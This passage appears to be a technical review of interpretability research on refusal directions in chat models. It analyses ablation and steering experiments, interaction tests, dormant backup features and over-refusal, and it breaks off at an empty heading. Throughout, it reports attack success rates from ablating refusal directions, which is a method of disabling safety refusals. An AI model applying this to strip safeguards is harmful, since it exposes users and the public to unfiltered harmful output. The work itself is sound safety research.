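In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's sentiment tasks, patching along a direction trained to make the model give the other answer moved the output of six small models 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess. The search for independent refusal directions also rewards larger effects, because it trains towards fixed target answers. They studied patching rather than ablation and did not test refusal, so the parallel is only suggestive. Still, the attack success rate after ablating an optimised direction may overstate how much of the model's ordinary refusal depends on that direction.

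### The length correction

A short calculation gives the exact amount by which ablation raises a cosine when it shortens the activation. The correction derived here does not come from Wollschläger and colleagues. Let $r$ and $v$ be orthogonal directions of length one, let $c = \cos(x, v)$, and let $x'$ be the activation with $v$ ablated. The component along $r$ stays the same, and the length shrinks:

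$$\lVert x'\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - (v^{\top}x)^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2(1 - c^2)$$

Dividing the component by the new length gives

$$\cos(x', r) = \frac{\cos(x, r)}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

Ablating $v$ thus raises the cosine with every orthogonal direction by the same factor, even if the two directions do not interact causally. The increase is 0.5% when $c = 0.1$, about 5% when $c = 0.3$ and 15% when $c = 0.5$. It would be 22% at 0.57, the average cosine for refused instructions in Zhao and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment. The factor does not compound across layers. If the ablation changed nothing that later layers wrote, each later activation would be the normal one without its component along $v$, and the same formula would apply with the value of $c$ at that layer.

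Two orthogonal directions that are both present in the activation therefore violate the definition at the first ablated layer, before the model has computed anything from the change. For the cosine with $r$ to stay exactly the same there, the two directions would need a small overlap. With $a = \cos(x, r)$, the condition is

$$r^{\top}v = \frac{a\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - c^2}\right)}{c} \approx \frac{ac}{2}$$

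If $a$ and $c$ are both 0.3, this is about 0.046. Since $a$ and $c$ differ from prompt to prompt, no fixed pair can satisfy the condition exactly on all of them.

This also weakens the earlier argument that the trained pair's steady cosines are evidence against an artefact of the measure. The search penalised changes in the cosine, so it could have found directions with a slight overlap or small interaction that offset the length effect.

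The length effect can also hide a real influence. Suppose $c = 0.3$ and removing $v$ makes later layers write less along $r$, so that the component along $r$ falls by 5%. The cosine becomes $0.95 \times 1.048 = 0.996$ of its former value, and the directions appear independent. Researchers should therefore track the projection $r^{\top}x$ as well as the cosine, because when the directions are orthogonal, only the layers' outputs can change the projection.

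Tracking the projection alone would miss something too. After the root-mean-square normalisation that precedes each layer in most current open chat models, the component along $r$ in $d$ dimensions is

$$\frac{r^{\top}x}{\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}\,\cos(x, r)$$

Apart from any learned rescaling of the coordinates, the cosine measures how strongly the next layer receives $r$, so the 5% increase is a real change in that layer's input.

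Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this kind of rescaling matters. They ablated individual attention heads and found that later parts of the model often made up some of the lost effect. They attribute possibly 30% of this compensation to normalisation, since the ablated activation was shorter and the final normalisation step amplified what remained. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, the change in the score (logit) of the correct next token is

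$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Take a token with a score of 10 and a head that contributed 0.5. If the ablation shortens the activation enough to make $S/S' = 1.05$, the score changes by $0.5 - 0.525 = -0.025$, and the head seems almost irrelevant.

A further control, fixing the normalisation factors, separates rescaling from a layer's response to the missing direction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used it in a search for backup components, which take over when others are removed. The study recorded the factors of GPT-2 small in a normal run and reused them in the ablated run, which raised its score for identifying known backups from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. In a test of refusal directions, a cross-effect that disappeared when the factors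 were fixed would come from rescaling, while one that remained would be better evidence that some layer responds to $v$ itself.

### Tolerance and controls

Exact equality never holds in practice, so the test needs a tolerance. An absolute tolerance on the cosine would favour faint directions, as the penalty does. A relative measure based on the projection avoids this:

$$E_{v\to r}^{(l)} = \frac{\sum_p \left|r^{\top}y_v^{(l)}(p) - r^{\top}x^{(l)}(p)\right|}{\sum_p \left|r^{\top}x^{(l)}(p)\right|}$$

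The sums run over prompts $p$. In the toy layer, ablating $v$ reduces the component along $r$ from 3 to 1, so $E_{v\to r} = 2/3$, and $E_{r\to v} = 0$. The measure takes absolute values prompt by prompt because changes of opposite sign would otherwise cancel. If ablating $v$ raised the component along $r$ by 1 on half the prompts and lowered it by 1 on the other half, the mean would not change. When $r$ is almost absent from the activations, the denominator is close to zero and the measure becomes unstable. This instability is a useful warning that a test of independence reveals little about such a direction.

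A control shows how large $E$ becomes when the ablated direction has no particular connection with $r$. The usual control, ablating a random direction, removes too little of the activation. With $c = 0.3$, ablating $v$ removes 9% of the activation's squared length, whereas ablating a random direction in 1,536 dimensions removes about 0.07% on average, roughly 140 times less. A better control would also include random mixtures of the directions along which activations vary most, chosen so that ablating each one removes about as much squared length as ablating $v$.

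*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* applied several of these precautions in OLMo-3, although it measured behaviour and not the expression of directions. It ablated a refusal direction and a moral judgement direction separately, comparing each with five random directions and a persona direction. The persona direction is a valuable extra control because the model presumably uses it more than a random one. Ablating the judgement direction raised the refusal rate by 12 percentage points relative to the random directions (95% interval 6 to 19). Twelve of the 100 harmful requests changed from an answer to a refusal, and none changed the other way. Ablating the refusal direction left the accuracy of moral judgements within 0.7 points of the random directions. The test could detect a change in accuracy of about 13 points, so the study does not treat this null result as proof that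 no influence exists.

### Positions, prompts and interventions the penalty leaves out

The penalty covers only tokens in the prompt, not the answer the model writes. Wollschläger and colleagues define it at the last token of the prompt, but their appendix describes an average over the tokens of the harmful instructions. Leaving out the generated text could matter a lot for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computed refusal directions at the end of the prompt and within the chain of thought, and the cosines between the two were generally low. This suggests that a test at the end of the prompt may miss directions that matter later.

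The choice of layer also matters. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* ablated features aligned with its direction for harmful requests at three layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. This had almost no effect on compliance with self-reference requests at layer 20, but raised it by 0.65 on a five-point scale at layer 31. The 95% interval for that increase ran from 0.05 to 1.35, and the evaluation used at most 20 prompts per category. Two directions that seem separate in the middle of a model may therefore interact near the end, where the penalty stops.

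The penalty used only harmful prompts. Models also refuse some harmless requests, and directions that are independent on harmful prompts may not be independent on those. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that a single direction accounted for 79.7% of the variation among harmful-refusal directions from different tasks, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components. Ablating the global refusal direction suppressed mistaken refusals 67% as much as correct ones. Testing independence on both kinds of prompt would show whether the interaction between two directions depends on the request being harmful.

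The definition also covers ablation alone, and in the earlier toy layer adding enough of $v$ changed the component along $r$ on a prompt where ablating $v$ did not. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a similar point about ablation in general, treating it as one uncalibrated dose among many. In a task about factual verdicts, they found that the response of many later units followed a straight line,

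$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose and $\gamma_r$ a fixed slope for each unit. The pattern held for 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined in four models. If refusal directions behaved like this, a pair with no cross-effect under ablation would have a slope of zero and should have no cross-effect under steering either. The other 13 directions are a reason to test this instead of assuming it, by adding several multiples of $v$ and measuring the projection on $r$ each time.

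## Ablating two directions together

One direction can change another's effect on refusal without changing its expression, because a later step in the model may use both. Detecting this requires a joint test, in which the researcher ablates each direction separately, then both together, and compares how much refusal each ablation removes.

In the earlier example, a later layer refuses only when both directions are present, so each direction loses its influence once the other is gone. Either direction can also be enough on its own. Suppose a later unit produces a refusal score of $\min(4, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two directions in the activation and both equal 4. Ablating either direction alone leaves the score at 4, and ablating both lowers it to 0.

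### The four conditions

Let $S$ be a score for how strongly the model favours refusing. The test measures it with neither direction ablated ($S_0$), with only $A$ ablated ($S_A$), with only $B$ ablated ($S_B$) and with both ablated ($S_{AB}$). The effect of each ablation is the drop from $S_0$:

$$d_A = S_0 - S_A, \qquad d_B = S_0 - S_B, \qquad d_{AB} = S_0 - S_{AB}$$

The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects:

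$$I = d_{AB} - (d_A + d_B) = (S_A - S_{AB}) - (S_0 - S_B)$$

The right-hand side is the effect of ablating $B$ after ablating $A$, minus the effect of ablating $B$ alone. The table shows the results for four simple models.

| How refusal depends on $A$ and $B$ | $S_0$ | $S_A$ | $S_B$ | $S_{AB}$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own contribution to the score | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| $A$ affects refusal only by producing $B$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
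| Refusal needs both | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 | +6 |

The joint test gives the same numbers when $A$ produces $B$ and when refusal needs both. Measuring the expression of $B$ after ablating $A$ distinguishes these cases, because the ablation weakens $B$ only if $A$ produces it. A researcher therefore needs both kinds of test. An interaction of zero also does not establish separate mechanisms, since the model may still respond only to the sum of the two contributions, as in the earlier example.

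### The choice of scale

The interaction depends on how we measure refusal. Suppose the score is the log-odds of refusing, so that the probability of refusal is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S}}$$

If the log-odds of refusal start at 4 and each of two ablations subtracts 3, the probability of refusal is 0.98 with neither ablation, 0.73 with either one alone and 0.12 with both. Each ablation alone lowers the probability by 0.25, so the single effects sum to 0.50, but the two together lower it by 0.86. The effects add exactly in log-odds but look much more than additive in refusal rate.

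The impression reverses if the score starts at 1. The probability of refusal is then 0.73 with neither direction ablated, 0.12 with one ablated and 0.007 with both. Each ablation alone lowers it by 0.61, and the two together lower it by only 0.72. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat where the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the effect of a given change in log-odds on the refusal rate depends on where the change starts.

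Log-odds are a reasonable default scale for testing whether the effects of two ablations add. A model's output layer computes the log-odds of one word against another as an inner product with the final activation, so separate contributions to that activation add on this scale, apart from the final normalisation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a similar pattern for additive steering: persona-matching behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as the strength of the added vector grew, which corresponds to a straight line in log-odds. Ablation is less regular because it removes a different amount on each prompt, and the effects of two ablations in the middle layers may not add.

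Wollschläger and colleagues generated answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Each prompt therefore gives a single outcome, and the refusal rate depends on how scores are spread across prompts. Suppose the model refuses when a prompt's score is above zero, each of two ablations lowers every score by 3, and both together lower it by 6. If all the scores lie between 4 and 5, neither ablation alone changes any answer, but both together change all of them. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, each ablation alone changes 30% of the answers and both together change 60%.

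An increasing transformation of the score can remove some interactions but not others. If ablating either direction lowers the score whether or not the other is ablated, some such transformation makes the interaction zero. It only has to make the drop from $S_0$ to the higher single-ablation score equal to the drop from the lower one to $S_{AB}$. No such transformation exists if an ablation has an effect in only one of the two cases, or if its effect changes sign between them. Every model in the table except separate contributions has an interaction that cannot be removed. A vanishing effect is therefore stronger evidence than the size of $I$, provided the measured rate isn't stuck near 0% or 100%.

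### Joint ablation in Gemma 2 2B

Wollschläger and colleagues ablated growing sets of the representationally independent directions they had found in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each added direction and, with four or more, exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. The gains became small after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no improvement over ablating one. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and are not "different manifestations of a single mechanism".

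The result rules out the possibility that all the directions act through a bottleneck that any one ablation closes completely, because ablating more directions would then have changed nothing.

But several pieces of a single vector would also produce the rising curve. Suppose one mechanism writes a vector $w$ of length one, and a later layer reads refusal as $w^{\top}x$. Take four directions $r_1, \dots, r_4$ of length one that are orthogonal to each other, with $r_i^{\top}w = 1/2$ for each. Ablating any $k$ of them from $x = w$ leaves a reading of

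$$w^{\top}x' = 1 - \frac{k}{4}$$

Adding any $r_i$ raises refusal, and ablating it lowers refusal. Ablating one leaves the components along the other three unchanged, and the effect of ablating several together is exactly the sum of their separate effects. The four directions would pass every test so far, even though the model has only one mechanism. The search excluded pieces of the difference-in-means vector, because ablating that vector would have reduced each piece's expression. It did not exclude pieces of some other vector, so the independent directions might all be parts of one further mechanism.

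The comparison with difference-in-means directions from several layers doesn't settle this, because those directions probably overlap a lot, so ablating them together may remove little more than ablating one. A closer control would split one known refusal direction into orthogonal pieces of this kind and check whether ablating them one after another produces a similar curve.

The training targets make a shared final step more plausible. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the targets were shared, and those targets came from the difference-in-means direction. The model's answers with that direction ablated served as examples of compliance, and its answers with the direction added served as examples of refusal. The search therefore rewarded each new direction for reproducing the effects of the difference-in-means direction. Directions found this way could differ inside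 the model and still act on the same choice of opening words.

The choice of scale also affects how much each direction seems to contribute. On the benchmark JailbreakBench, the attack success rate for Gemma 2 2B was 2.5% without intervention and 78.6% with the difference-in-means direction ablated. These are log-odds of −3.7 and 1.3, a shift of 5.0. If ablating the first independent direction brought the rate to about 36%, the figure from a related experiment, it shifted the log-odds by 3.1. Ablating three directions together did not exceed the difference-in-means result, so the second and third would have added at most 1.9 between them. Two directions as strong as the first would have given about 92% if their effects added in log-odds. The shortfall might reflect overlap, or the later directions might be weaker by themselves. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the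 joint effect with the sum of the single effects, but Wollschläger and colleagues compared it with the difference-in-means baseline.

Ablating two directions together may also damage the model. The search limited each direction's side effects on harmless prompts only when that direction was ablated alone, and the published benchmark scores cover only single directions. If the judge scores incoherent answers as failures, damage would explain the levelling-off better than the rise. But damage can also raise the attack success rate, at least in small models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) ablated up to five random directions in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and its attack success rate rose from 22% to 45%. The larger models did not show this effect, and the 8-billion and 14-billion ones refused exactly as often with ten random directions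 ablated as with none. Gemma 2 2B is close in size to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a joint ablation there needs a control that ablates the same number of random directions.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with the Gemma result. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control of a behaviour. Let $C(k)$ be the degree of control with a $k$-dimensional subspace. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if

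$$C(k+1) \ge C(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad C(k) \approx C(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

so that control improves up to $t$ and then saturates. The condition has to hold both for additive steering and for ablation. For ablation, $C$ is the share of answers that no longer refuse and are also coherent. For additive steering, it is the share that refuse and are coherent.

They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One dimension was about enough for refusals that come from safety training. This held under both interventions. With ablation, it also held when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests.

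Wang and colleagues built their subspaces in three ways from 200 differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. One method averaged the differences within clusters, which for a single cluster gives the difference-in-means direction. The others were singular value decomposition and principal component analysis (PCA), which both find the dominant directions among the differences. All three methods worked in Qwen, but PCA did not work in Llama, probably because it first subtracts the average difference and so discards the difference-in-means direction. The other two methods keep the average and may both find nearly the same vector. PCA's success in Qwen is therefore better evidence than the success of the other methods that distinct directions can control refusal.

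For general refusal, where an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even five dimensions were not enough. In Llama, additive control levelled off at about three dimensions with one construction, but ablation was ineffective in all four test settings. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but made many answers incoherent. Directions from safety refusals also did little to suppress general refusals, so the two kinds of refusal appear to rely on different parts of the activation.

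One direction is also not enough for mistaken refusals of harmless requests, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found to need more components than correct refusals.

### Reconciling the two results

The findings that one direction is enough to control safety refusal and that ablating four or five independent directions keeps reducing it are compatible, because the researchers asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked how many dimensions suffice, and Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether directions other than the best one also contribute. A model could add a large contribution and several smaller ones into a single refusal score. Removing the large one might be enough to stop refusal, and so might removing enough of the smaller ones.

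A ceiling effect would hide smaller contributions in Wang and colleagues' data. If ablating the main direction lowers the log-odds of refusal from 4 to −4, the probability of refusal falls to 0.018. Ablating a second direction that lowers the log-odds by another 2 reduces the probability to 0.002, a change too small to detect with 50 prompts per setting. In Gemma, the first of the independent directions has a weaker effect, so the effects of the others are easier to see. A saturated refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that no other direction contributes to the score. It does show that any other route to refusal either passes through the ablated direction or is too weak to sustain refusal without it.

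The studies also chose their additional directions by different criteria. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from the structure of the activations, so their third or fifth dimension may capture the topic or tone of the prompts and be unrelated to refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to choose directions for their effect on refusal. They ablated at every layer, while Wang and colleagues ablated only in the middle third, so later layers could write the component back. Wang and colleagues also count an incoherent answer as a failure of control, so a dimension that weakens refusal but damages coherence can appear to add no control. In Qwen, ablating three or five dimensions reduced both coherence and the control score.

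Winninger compared several ways of finding directions in the same models, and the results depended strongly on the method. The table gives attack success rates after ablating one, three and five directions, found either with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues or with a classifier that Winninger trained on activations. Without ablation, the rates were between 0% and 2%.

| Model | Source of the directions | One | Three | Five |
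|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gradient method | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Classifier | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Gradient method | 52% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Classifier | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Gradient method | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Classifier | 20% | 62% | 73% |

In Qwen 3 4B, one direction gives 52% with either method. Further directions add little control with the gradient method, which fits Wang and colleagues' definition of a one-dimensional behaviour, but control keeps growing up to five directions with the other method. Steering dimensionality therefore depends on both the model and the procedure used to find the directions, and an estimate of one means only that a particular procedure found no further directions that helped.

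Results also differed between models. Ablating the difference-in-means direction gave 65% in Qwen 2.5 7B but only 7% in Qwen 3 8B, which writes a chain of thought before it answers. Winninger takes this as evidence that refusal in large reasoning models occupies several dimensions. The larger models might instead rely on a direction that none of the methods found.

Some of Winninger's later directions may not be refusal directions. When he added the directions to Qwen 3 8B's activations, only the first clearly produced refusals. The second did so on some prompts before the output turned to nonsense, and the rest had little or no effect. Leaving the first direction out of the ablated set also greatly reduced the set's effect. That fits one dominant direction with weaker ones that add to its effect, but it could equally mean that the later directions matter only once the first has been ablated.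 He ablated the later directions only partially, in proportion to their weight in the classifier, so the table doesn't report full joint ablations.

Log-odds are hard to use in practice. In the same data, Qwen 3 8B complied with none of the test prompts before intervention, and a rate of 0% has infinite log-odds. A score based on the first word of the answer would avoid this, but Winninger reports that detecting words such as "I" or "Sure" doesn't measure refusal well. Winninger also reports that changing a judge model's instructions can change its scores.

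### Training data and the number of dimensions

The number of refusal dimensions may depend on how varied the refusals in the training data were. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. When training teaches a model to begin a refusal with the token $r$, the gradient of the loss at the last layer is

$$g = -w_r + Wp$$

where $w_r$ is the unembedding vector of $r$, $W$ is the matrix of all unembedding vectors and $p$ holds the model's predicted probabilities. If every refusal begins with the same token, every example contributes the same term $-w_r$, and the updates concentrate around one direction.

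Labunets measures the concentration by stable rank, a smooth version of the number of dimensions a matrix uses:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the matrix that records each example's first refusal token, this equals one divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 5 if five first tokens are equally common, and 1.25 if one token starts 80% of refusals.

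In controlled fine-tuning runs, activations had higher stable rank when the training openings were more varied, and ablating a single difference-in-means direction removed less refusal. Training gradients only partly matched the final refusal directions, and the experiments cover one small model. Still, the results suggest why refusal might look one-dimensional in one model and not in another. A model trained on varied openings could need several directions for its refusals without having several mechanisms for deciding to refuse.

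### Dormant backups

Joint ablation can also involve parts of the model that play no role in ordinary refusals. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used 861 harmful prompts to look for sparse autoencoder features whose removal turned a refusal into an answer. They found 110 such features in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. Unexpectedly, 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter.

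Ablating an inactive feature has no effect unless ablating other features makes it active. To test for this, Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation. The number of prompts on which refusal failed fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that ablating only the active features let the inactive ones become active and restore refusal. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features, which removed refusal on no prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma.

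The inference is sound, but the silent features may not be backups for judging harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active once the others were ablated, and about 97% of those fired on the marker that opens the text. Each position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so activations on the opening marker cannot depend on the request that follows. The features that fired there must be responding to the ablation itself. They could still influence refusal, since later positions read from the first one. When Prakash and colleagues raised the features on the opening marker, Gemma described harmless activities such as meditation as dangerous, and at higher strengths refused to discuss them. Llama only produced stray uses of "no". The evidence for a backup that produces refusal is therefore better in Gemma, where the silent features also fired on a wider range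 of tokens. The exact counts depend on the autoencoder, because retraining one from a different random start can yield mostly different features.

Backup distorts the single and joint tests in different ways. Suppose $A$ contributes 3 to a refusal score of 4, and $B$ contributes nothing while $A$ is present but adds 2 when $A$ is missing. Similar results can occur without anything switching on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some apparent self-repair happens because one component already counteracts another in the normal model and stops when the other is removed. In the second row of the table, $A$ again contributes 3, and $B$ responds to it by subtracting 1.

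| How $B$ relates to $A$ | $S_0$ | $S_A$ | $S_B$ | $S_{AB}$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ is a dormant backup for $A$ | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| $B$ opposes $A$ | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | +1 |

With a dormant backup, ablating $A$ alone lowers the score by 1, a third of what $A$ contributes. Ablating $B$ alone does nothing, so a search that tests directions one at a time would discard it. The full loss of 3 appears only when both are ablated. The interaction is positive for both dormant and opposing components, but ablating an opposing component alone raises refusal. In a GPT-2 circuit that predicts names, all seven attention heads that followed Ahmad and colleagues' law for the response to ablation were opposing components.

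A rising joint curve, like the one in Gemma 2 2B, could therefore come partly from removing backups of a mechanism that the earlier ablations had already disabled. Whether a backup counts as a separate mechanism depends on the purpose. A backup doesn't help explain how the model ordinarily refuses, but it matters to anyone who wants refusal to survive damage to one direction. Researchers can detect a backup $B$ with the test of representational independence, because ablating $A$ raises the expression of $B$, but only if they already have $B$ to measure.

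A researcher can also isolate the part of $B$'s contribution that appears in response to the loss of $A$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* defines the repair by a component $u$, after the ablation of a set of components $Q$, as

$$\text{repair}(u \mid Q) = m(\text{ablate } Q) - m(\text{ablate } Q,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour and freezing holds $u$ at the value it had in the normal run. Freezing differs from ablating when $u$ already contributes something. If $B$ normally adds 1 and rises to 3 when $A$ is gone, ablating $B$ as well removes 3, but freezing it removes only the 2 that came from the response. The study tested twelve combinations of prompts and attention heads, none of them about refusal. In eleven, the components whose ablation mattered more after the main heads had gone also tended to be the ones that did more repair.

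Prakash and colleagues fitted a model with pairwise terms to the activations to find features to add to their original set, and then ablated only the added features. In Llama, this removed refusal on 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the original set and weakened the rest by 81%. If the two sets were backups for each other, ablating either alone would leave refusal in place, so the Llama sets look more like successive or jointly necessary parts of one process. In Gemma, ablating the added set alone removed refusal on only 3% of prompts, and ablating the original set switched off every feature in the added one.

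They also take the pairwise model's success as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly, because the features it selected removed refusal on far more prompts than those selected by a linear classifier. However, they trained both models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the pairwise terms describe which combinations of features mark a prompt as harmful. Only a joint ablation can show how the effects of those features on refusal combine.

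## Comparing the effects and shared features of different refusal directions

Two directions that raise refusal by the same amount may do so through separate parts of the model, so matching refusal rates are weak evidence of a single mechanism. Joad and colleagues compared refusal rates, but also how the model words its refusals, what ablating each direction removes, and which internal features the directions share. They conclude that their directions act as one control over whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. Their data support a substantial shared component more firmly than a single control.

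### Eleven categories in two clusters

Joad and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. For each of 11 categories, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. Six categories cover safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests the model can't properly answer because they treat it as a human, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer or need an ability it lacks. The last category comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

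The paper describes the typical cosine between two of these directions as 0.4 to 0.6. In its matrix for Gemma, 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The directions form two clusters, one containing the six safety categories and XSTest, and the other containing the four non-safety directions. The average cosine is 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them. All three averages are far above chance.

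Two pairs of directions are close to orthogonal, and both include the XSTest direction. Its cosine is −0.06 with the direction for incomplete requests and 0.10 with the direction for unsupported requests. XSTest may look more distinct partly because it is the only category with its own harmless prompts. The other ten categories share a pool, which can raise the cosines among them. The choice of harmless prompts can't be the whole explanation, because XSTest's cosine with the crime direction is 0.72.

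Subject matter alone doesn't explain the differences either. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects without seeing their categories, and every category covered many subjects.

In a separate experiment, Joad and colleagues compared correct refusals with mistaken ones. One direction separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, and the other separated refused harmless prompts from answered harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10, although repeated estimates of each direction agreed well (0.92 and 0.77). *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that ablating one global direction can suppress both kinds of refusal, so the low similarity doesn't show that they are independent.

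### Refusal rates below the ceiling

Joad and colleagues added each refusal direction to the model's activations and measured refusal on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

Most directions in Llama and Qwen had similar effects. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which in Llama produced refusal rates of 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones. In Qwen the rates were 50% and 47%, which is no increase.

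Rates this close to 100% can't reveal differences between directions. The same problem affects a robustness check in which the researchers rebuilt Gemma's directions from up to 128 prompts. The rates changed by at most four percentage points, but most had little room to change.

The paper's results for several steering strengths are more informative. The table gives the range of refusal rates in Gemma across the directions in each cluster.

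| Strength | Non-safety directions, harmful prompts | Non-safety directions, harmless prompts | Safety directions, harmful prompts | Safety directions, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95% | 20–24% | 93–97% | 21–29% |
| 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% | 100% | 98–100% |

The directions' effects differ before refusal rates reach their ceiling. At a strength of 30, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, while the non-safety directions made it refuse about 40%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rates become nearly identical at high strength but differ at moderate strength. They maintain that the directions share one trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

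Two directions could differ in potency and still act through a single control. If the log-odds of refusal rise half as steeply along one direction as along another, the first needs about twice the strength for the same effect. For example, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts at a strength of 30, and the direction for humanizing requests reached the same rate at 60.

A fairer test of the shared trade-off compares directions at the same rate of harmful refusal, adjusting the strength of each direction to reach that rate. When Gemma refused 95% of harmful prompts, it refused 22% of harmless prompts with the crime direction, 38% with the humanizing direction and 69% with the direction for unsupported requests. These differences don't rule out a single trade-off, because the harmful refusal rate is so close to 100% that a large change in the underlying score would barely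 change it.

The refusal rates also don't match the baseline. The unsteered model should refuse half of the harmless prompts, yet the model steered at the lowest strength refused only 20% to 29%. Adding a refusal direction should not halve mistaken refusals, so the researchers may have used different prompts for these runs. Comparing directions at the same strength is still useful, but comparing them with the unsteered model is not.

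The results for Llama at low strengths have similar problems. They start at 44% and 26% instead of 50%, and the reported accuracy doesn't follow from the two refusal rates. At the highest strength in this set, the model refused 46% to 55% of harmful requests with the non-safety directions and 56% to 60% with the safety directions. The effects were similar there partly because they were all small.

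The best evidence for a shared trade-off comes from a second set of steering directions, which Joad and colleagues built by averaging the vectors of ten sparse autoencoder features that were more often active on refused prompts. In Gemma, refusal rates started near the expected 50%. At a middle strength, the model refused 58% to 89% of harmful prompts and 49% to 71% of harmless ones, depending on the direction, and directions that raised one rate more usually raised the other more too. With 100 prompts of each kind, most departures from this pattern are small enough to be noise. In Llama, the pattern failed at the highest strength, where the feature direction for crime made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

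### Separate routes to the same refusal rate

Even if the two curves were identical below the ceiling, the directions could still act through separate mechanisms. Suppose a model has one detector for harm and another for missing information, and it refuses when either exceeds a threshold. Adding enough of either detector's direction makes the model refuse everything. If the detectors are equally sensitive, the two curves match at every strength, although neither detector works through the other.

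Reasoning models may have two routes to refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that keeping the chain of thought fixed partly counteracted interventions on a model's activations, and that the chain of thought also influenced refusal without any such intervention. It concludes that the text of the reasoning and the residual stream carry refusal signals in parallel. A single refusal rate can't separate their contributions.

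Two directions with different effects may still share a later step, so different effects alone don't show that the mechanisms are entirely separate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* considers this possibility for its harmful-request and self-reference directions. At layer 9, ablating the harmful-request features changed compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 on the study's five-point scale, while ablating the self-reference features changed compliance with self-reference requests by 0.35. At layer 20, the changes were 0.85 for harmful requests and 0.20 for self-reference requests, although the confidence interval for the 0.20 included zero.

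The paper cites the different layer profiles as evidence for two separate circuits. But two classifiers that form at different depths and feed a single refusal step would produce the same profiles. The effect of the harmful-request features on self-reference requests at layer 31 fits this explanation at least as well as the two-circuit one.

### Differences in refusal style

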